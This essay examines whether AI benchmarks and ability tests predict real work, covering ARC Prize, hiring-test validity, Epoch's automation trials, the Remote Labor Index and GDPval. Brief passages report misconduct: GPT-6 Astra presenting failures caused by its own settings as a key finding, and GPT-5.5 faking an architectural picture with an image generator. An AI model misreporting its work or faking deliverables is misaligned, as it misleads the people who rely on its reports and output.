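Greg Brockman's reasons for thinking that OpenAI had reached AGI had little to do with learning efficiency. Fortune (2026) reported that he saw computer use as a possible start of the "AGI era". Since 2015 he had been thinking about an AI that could use a computer as a person does, and Astra could do that. He had once expected AGI to arrive in a single moment but now thought it had come in pieces, so calling Astra the first AGI was a reasonable choice but not the only one. According to Constantin, he told reporters "I think we're there" and left readers to decide for themselves whether the model qualified. Siegler quotes The New Stack's account, in which he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people might later see Astra as the model that marked its arrival.

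So Brockman gave a personal judgement, with no threshold that a test result could contradict. His argument does have some force, because much paid work happens on a computer, and a system that can operate any program through the screen can at least attempt most of it without anyone building a special connection for each task. Such a system is general in the sense that it can try many tasks, but that doesn't show how many it does well or how quickly it learns the ones it can't do.

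On learning, the strongest evidence for his conclusion came from ARC Prize's test, on which Astra was more efficient than the human baseline. ARC Prize still declined to call the model AGI. Its definition covers any skill a human can acquire, and games with fixed rules and definite goals are only a small part of that. Running a shop or raising a child has no clear point at which you have succeeded, and the rules can change while you are learning them.

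ARC Prize warned when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, which makes it harder to accuse the organization of changing its standard later. It treats the test as a minimum requirement. Failing is evidence against a claim of AGI, and ARC Prize used the spring 2026 scores this way, but passing only removes that evidence. In September it added that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. By December no model had done so, and the best score was 81.2%. A critic could reply that an AGI should not have to play without its memory, since a person doesn't have to.

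The larger difficulty is that ARC Prize chooses tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. When models master one set, the designers look for another, and each new test will show a gap between people and AI because they designed it to show one. Chollet accepted this in December 2024, after o3's results on the first test, writing that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That criterion is clear, but no single score can show that it has been met, and a failure to find such tasks might only mean that the designers had run out of ideas.

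ARC Prize's next test may not fit the criterion. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will target an "invention gap" with tasks that need genuinely new ideas. ARC Prize is already impressed by what machines can do with well-defined problems, and cites a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. But few people ever have an idea that is new to the world. Unless the tasks need ideas that are new only to the player, the test will no longer be easy for humans, and most people would fail it too.

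## Whether scores predict performance on real work

ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, as do most tests for people and machines. Paid work often has neither, so a test score is useful to an employer only if higher scorers tend to do better work later. Predictive validity is the correlation between test scores and an outcome outside the test, such as later job performance.

Most other checks on a test use only its scores. A test can give consistent results, and its items can cluster neatly into abilities, even if those abilities make no difference to anything else the test-taker does. An outcome from outside the test is independent evidence, though it has errors too. For example, a manager may rate favourites too highly, and a good worker can have a bad year.

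### What ability tests predict about people

For more than twenty years, psychologists usually put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51, a figure that Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998. Researchers reach a figure that high by correcting a lower observed correlation twice.

Suppose the test scores of a firm's workers correlate 0.25 with their managers' ratings. Managers disagree with one another, so the ratings might have a reliability of 0.6, and Spearman's correction (here, dividing by √0.6) raises the correlation to 0.32. The firm also turned away some weak applicants, and the narrower range of ability lowered the correlation further. If the applicants' scores were 1.5 times as spread out as the workers' scores, the corrected figure is

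0.32 × 1.5 / √(1 + 0.32² × (1.5² − 1)) ≈ 0.45

In 2022 Paul Sackett and three colleagues argued that researchers had often been wrong to make the second correction. Most of the old studies had tested people who already held the job and had been hired without the test. Hiring people without the test narrows the range of their scores only a little. Without the correction in those studies, the estimate fell from 0.51 to 0.31. Sackett and others then analysed 113 studies from this century, covering about 40,000 workers, and in 2024 reported a correlation of 0.22 after corrections.

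Other psychologists, including In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth, replied that employers do select for ability indirectly, through qualifications and interviews, so making no correction is also a mistake. The right correction depends on how selective those employers were, which few of the old studies recorded, so reanalysing them may never settle the dispute. Both sides agree that the correlation is positive. If ability and performance follow bell curves, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen workers is the better worker 67% of the time at a correlation of 0.51, 60% at 0.31 and 57% at 0.22.

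Mental ability can matter more at work than these modest figures suggest. Employers look for what distinguishes one candidate from another and assume that all of them share the basic abilities, as Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. A warehouse manager doesn't test whether applicants know that a box still exists after someone puts it behind another box. The manager can't assume that a machine knows this, so evidence that a test works for hiring people is weak support for using it to choose software.

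### The jagged frontier

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues, who gave some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group access to GPT-4. On 18 tasks in developing a new product, those with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better. Another task required comparing a company's figures with interview notes, and GPT-4 tended to give a plausible wrong answer. About 84% of the consultants without GPT-4 solved this task, compared with about 65% of those who had it.

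The researchers chose the last task because they expected GPT-4 to fail at it, so the experiment can't show how common such failures were. Developers have also long since replaced that model. The experiment does show that skilled people could not reliably tell where the model would fail among tasks that seemed about equally hard.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing, November 2026), Mollick counts a system as AGI if it can match most experts in nearly every kind of thinking work done on a computer, and he judges that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 almost meets that standard. When asked to launch a business, the model read the public agendas of 201 local governments and planned a newsletter for equipment sales staff. Mollick thinks the remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. His definition excludes most actual jobs, because using a computer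 is only one part of them.

### One weak step in a long job

A single gap in ability can matter more in a job than in a test, because a job may need every step to go right. If a job has ten steps, and a system has a 90% chance of getting each one right regardless of the others, it will complete the whole job only about 35% of the time.

| Chance of success on the steps | Chance of completing the job |
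|---|---|
| 95% on all ten | 60% |
| 95% on nine, 50% on one | 32% |
| 99% on nine, 50% on one | 46% |
| 90.5% on all ten | 37% |

A system that is weak at one of a job's ten steps can still average 90.5% across them, which would look respectable on a leaderboard. But it completes fewer jobs than a system that scores 90.5% on every step, and repairing the weak step would help it more than making the other nine nearly perfect.

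If a supervisor notices every failure at the weak step and gives the system one more attempt, its chance of passing that step rises from 50% to 75%, and its chance of completing the job rises from 32% to 47%. This calculation holds only if the second attempt is independent of the first. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts by one model at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the gain would probably be smaller.

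### Trying to automate a research group

In early 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho began testing AI agents on three tasks that Epoch's staff had done. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes how he favoured work that needed long planning, creativity or taste, and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get the agents to do each task on their own. They failed all three, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

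A larger test followed in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* describe 11 tasks in five areas, from graphic design to planning research. Six models each received a workspace, a Google account and about the same context a new employee would get, and had one attempt at each task without help. Graders applied the standards they would apply to a colleague's work. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) in *We tried to automate Epoch*.

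Hong and colleagues warn that meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't put the models 65% of the way to automation, since they may have met the easier ones. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. Even if that report had met most of its requirements, it would still have given the reader a false conclusion.

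In November Epoch tested six newer models, and none reached the employee standard on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. The two models roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a buyer could not have predicted this difference from the index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

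This is the most direct comparison so far between a general index and ordinary paid work, but with only six models it can't give a reliable figure for predictive validity. If the true correlation were 0.5, a sample of that size could easily show anything from −0.5 to 0.9. The leading models also differ very little on the index, and Mantell and Stewart report that the top five scored between 166 and 169 in October. A narrow range lowers correlations, as it did for Spearman's critics at Columbia, so the index might still separate strong models from weak ones at work but fail to rank the strongest.

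Epoch's choice of tasks also affects the result. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task in October because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models pass makes it more likely that no remaining task meets the standard. The test also reflects the needs of one small research organisation whose staff care a great deal about clear graphics and well-chosen experiments.

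### Freelance projects and office documents

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, using 240 freelance projects that clients had already paid professionals to do in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The automation rate is the share of projects on which human judges rate the machine's work at least as good as the professional's. When the index appeared in 2025, the best system reached 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates for three 2026 models: 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

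A 15.8% success rate is 38 of 240 projects, with a standard error of a little over 2 points, so the rise since 2025 is far too large to be luck. Some of the rise comes from better test conditions. Models could now work on each project for up to 24 hours with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised the work until it accepted the result or the budget of $50 a project ($150 for Fable 5) ran out. The newer figures therefore measure a model together with a well-equipped harness, which is also how a firm would use one.

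The low rates contrast with scores on ability tests. A reader commenting on Hong and colleagues' article noted that GPT-5 scored 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, although Hendrycks and colleagues rated it at 57% of a well-educated adult's abilities. The two percentages measure different things, so they need not match, but an employer who took 57% to mean that GPT-5 could do about half of a freelancer's projects would have been badly wrong.

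These projects also show the limits of the ten-step calculation. If every extra hour of work added more steps of the same kind, success would fall steadily as projects got longer, and METR's time horizon depends on that pattern. But the Center for AI Safety found that success on its projects stayed flat or rose slightly with the time the professional had needed. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or playtest a game, which a skilled person does quickly. For mixed work, whether a project contains something the model can't do seems to matter more than its length.

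Models score much higher on GDPval, OpenAI's set of tasks from 44 occupations. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes one GDPval task, in which the model acts as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer and prepares a quote for a client. It receives the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, and has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards. OpenAI published some of the tasks, so later models may have been trained on them, which would inflate their scores. Mercor, a company that supplies expert-made data to AI developers, wrote new tasks of the same kind and kept them private.

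| Model | Public tasks | New private tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

The new tasks may be harder, which would lower every score, but that alone doesn't easily explain why Fable 5 went from last place to first. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.2, although the other four models were within 1.5 points of one another on the public tasks, so their order there meant little. Training on public material is one plausible explanation, but Mercor profits from demand for private tests, and these are only five models.

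Human judgement adds noise to both kinds of test. GDPval's graders agreed on which of two pieces of work was better only 70% of the time, according to the podcast notes of Justified Posteriors. If graders err independently and equally often, each picks the truly better piece about 82% of the time, so even a perfect measure of quality would disagree with a single grader on nearly one comparison in five. Using an AI judge doesn't solve this. The Center for AI Safety adjusted one until it matched human verdicts on older models, then found that it overestimated GPT-5.5's automation rate by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8's by 2.3, though it ranked the models almost correctly. GPT-5.5 had faked one architectural picture with an image generator, which a judge could discover only by inspecting the 3D model.

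Tests of professional work don't always agree either. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, which gives partial credit for multi-step assignments. Epoch's staff put it 17 points behind in the same month. The leaderboard had excluded nine of Fable's 122 tasks, and OpenAI ran the comparison, but the larger reason for the disagreement may be that the tests cover different work. A buyer who needs research reports and one who needs legal documents could sensibly choose different models. OpenAI also reported a gain of 6.2 points over GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, its internal successor to GDPval. The gain is evidence of progress, but it doesn't show how close the model is to a professional.

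### Matching a profile to a job

If the work differs so much, one total score can't suit every buyer. Prunty and colleagues therefore try to match each system's ability profile to what a particular job requires. They compare this to the high jump, where an athlete's 85% success rate does little to predict the next attempt unless we know how high the bar was. If we know the athlete can clear two metres and no more, we can predict failure at three. The researchers also argue that a weaker system with predictable failures can be more useful than a stronger one with unpredictable failures, because people know which work to check.

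To build the profiles, the researchers had two AI models rate 19,535 benchmark items on 18 abilities, using rubrics like those of ADeLe. The researchers dropped two abilities on which the raters disagreed too much, and merged the remaining 16 into eight because items tended to demand several at once. Six systems from Google and OpenAI then attempted the items. All six were strongest at knowledge, language or social understanding, and weakest at planning, reasoning about actions and keeping track of objects. The stronger Gemini models outperformed the others mainly in planning and combining information, and had little advantage in knowledge.

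Each of 410 employees in six fields chose the five most important activities in their work. For each activity, they imagined building a robot helper and divided 100 points among the five abilities it would need most. A system's suitability for an activity is the geometric mean of its abilities, weighted by those points, which on the paper's logarithmic scale is a weighted average of its scores. Suppose an activity depends 60% on knowledge and 40% on planning, and two systems both score 6.0 for knowledge. The system with Gemini 3.1 Pro's planning score of 4.25 would get 5.3, and the one with Gemini 3 Flash's 2.37 would get about 4.5.

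The points employees gave show which abilities matter for an activity, but not how much of each it requires. A receptionist and an air traffic controller might both give 30 points to attending to several things at once, and a system could be good enough at this for the front desk but dangerous in the control tower. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result a comparative score rather than a probability of success. They chose points because rating the demands of every real task would take employees far too long.

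The survey also found less variety than the method needs. Planning, knowledge, working memory, language and knowing how to carry out procedures received the most points for nearly every activity, whether it was managing people or checking stock. If jobs need much the same abilities and the six systems have much the same strengths, matching systems to jobs will mostly favour whichever system is strongest overall, and a simple total of each system's scores could do nearly as well.

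Before using the method on real systems, the researchers invented 20 systems with known profiles, simulated their answers and tried to recover the profiles. The shapes of the recovered profiles correlated 0.92 with the true ones. However, the researchers used the same assumptions to simulate the answers and to interpret them, including an assumption about how far one ability can make up for another. The check shows that the calculation works if those assumptions are true. The researchers leave for later the question of whether real tasks behave that way.

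### Why tests and work disagree

A system may do well on tests and badly at work because the tests leave out an ability that the work requires. Learning from experience may be one such ability. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a benchmark in which models repeatedly played a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, and showed little sign of improving with practice. Employees are expected to learn from their mistakes, but a test that allows one attempt at each item can't detect a failure to do so.

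The other common explanation is that tests are better defined than jobs. A test item comes with a clear question, the right files and an agreed way to mark the answer. On a real job, the client may not know what they want, the figures may be in a colleague's inbox, and it may be unclear when the work is finished. Hong and colleagues add that test makers prefer tasks they can grade easily, and that developers sometimes train for the test as a school might coach pupils for the SAT.

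The difference matters because an employer can write better instructions and tidy the files, but only a developer can supply a missing ability. The two explanations overlap, though, because coping with untidy work is also an ability. Prunty and colleagues would presumably count much of it as planning and control.

To find out why a model that does well on tests fails at a real job, researchers could clean up the job one step at a time, supplying missing facts, removing irrelevant files and saying what a good result looks like. If the model then did as well as it does on tests, the untidiness caused the failure. If it still failed in the same place, it probably lacks something the tests didn't measure. Researchers could also make a test untidier by adding irrelevant files or leaving an instruction vague. A set of tasks that Epoch AI describes alongside GDPval already includes files about unrelated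 clients. Researchers should also give people the tidy and untidy versions, because some untidy jobs are hard for everyone.

If existing tests miss an ability that matters at work, models with similar scores should perform differently at work depending on how much of that ability they have. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra would be a useful first pair to compare because they have similar index scores but a 17-point gap at Epoch. If one of them were better at, say, noticing its own errors, and the same pattern held across a few dozen models, that skill would be a strong candidate for the missing ability.

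The existing evidence gives some support to the idea that models lack an ability. Projects on the Remote Labor Index come with a written brief and the necessary files, and models still fail most of them. GPT-6 Astra's own settings caused the useless runs in its pilot experiment, so untidy instructions can't be the main reason it misread those runs. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics and still drew a cluttered chart. These are only a few cases, and a better brief might have prevented each failure. A line such as "check whether any empty answers come from your own settings" would probably have helped Astra, but whoever wrote it would already have done part of the job.

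### Whether job tests make ability tests unnecessary

Testing a system on a job seems like the obvious way to find out whether it can do that job. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue more broadly that systems should be judged by how well they perform across many tasks, and that assuming some hidden intelligence behind the performance adds nothing. In their comparison, models with higher ARC-AGI scores were not always preferred on LMArena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. They were also not reliably better at question answering or programming.

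The evidence for this argument is thin, since it comes from graphs of a few models, and a model can be popular with users without being good at a job. The argument is stronger for an employer who needs a system for only one job. If a system has done the accounts to the required standard for three months, the accounts department no longer needs to know its working memory score.

In a 2022 reanalysis of hiring research by Sackett and colleagues, work samples, in which applicants do a piece of the job, had a correlation of 0.33 with later performance, hardly higher than the 0.31 for mental ability tests. A sample of work may be too short or too artificial to represent the whole job. A machine can be tested for much longer than an applicant would accept, but long tests are expensive. At $150 a project, one run of the Remote Labor Index can cost up to $36,000, not counting the human judges, and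 the result applies to only one version of one model.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that tests of abilities and tests of real work complement each other. A job test shows whether a system succeeds, and an ability profile can suggest why it fails and what else it will probably fail at. Such predictions matter most for jobs that nobody has tested or that don't exist yet. They depend on ability scores predicting performance at work, and the closest thing to evidence so far is ADeLe's prediction of single answers on unseen benchmarks, which are still tests, not real work.

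Dhar and colleagues are closer to this position than their conclusion suggests. They reject a plain average because two systems can have the same average even if one fails the hardest tasks and the other fails trivial ones. They would therefore also record how success falls as difficulty rises. That requires a measure of what makes a task difficult, and ability ratings are one way to get it.

Prunty and colleagues compare their scores to an aptitude test that shortlists candidates before a probationary period. An employer could test that comparison by giving several systems a trial on, say, thirty activities, half with high suitability scores and half with low ones. Judges would mark the results without seeing the scores. If the systems did no better on the high-scoring activities, the employer could drop the profile and rely on the trials alone.
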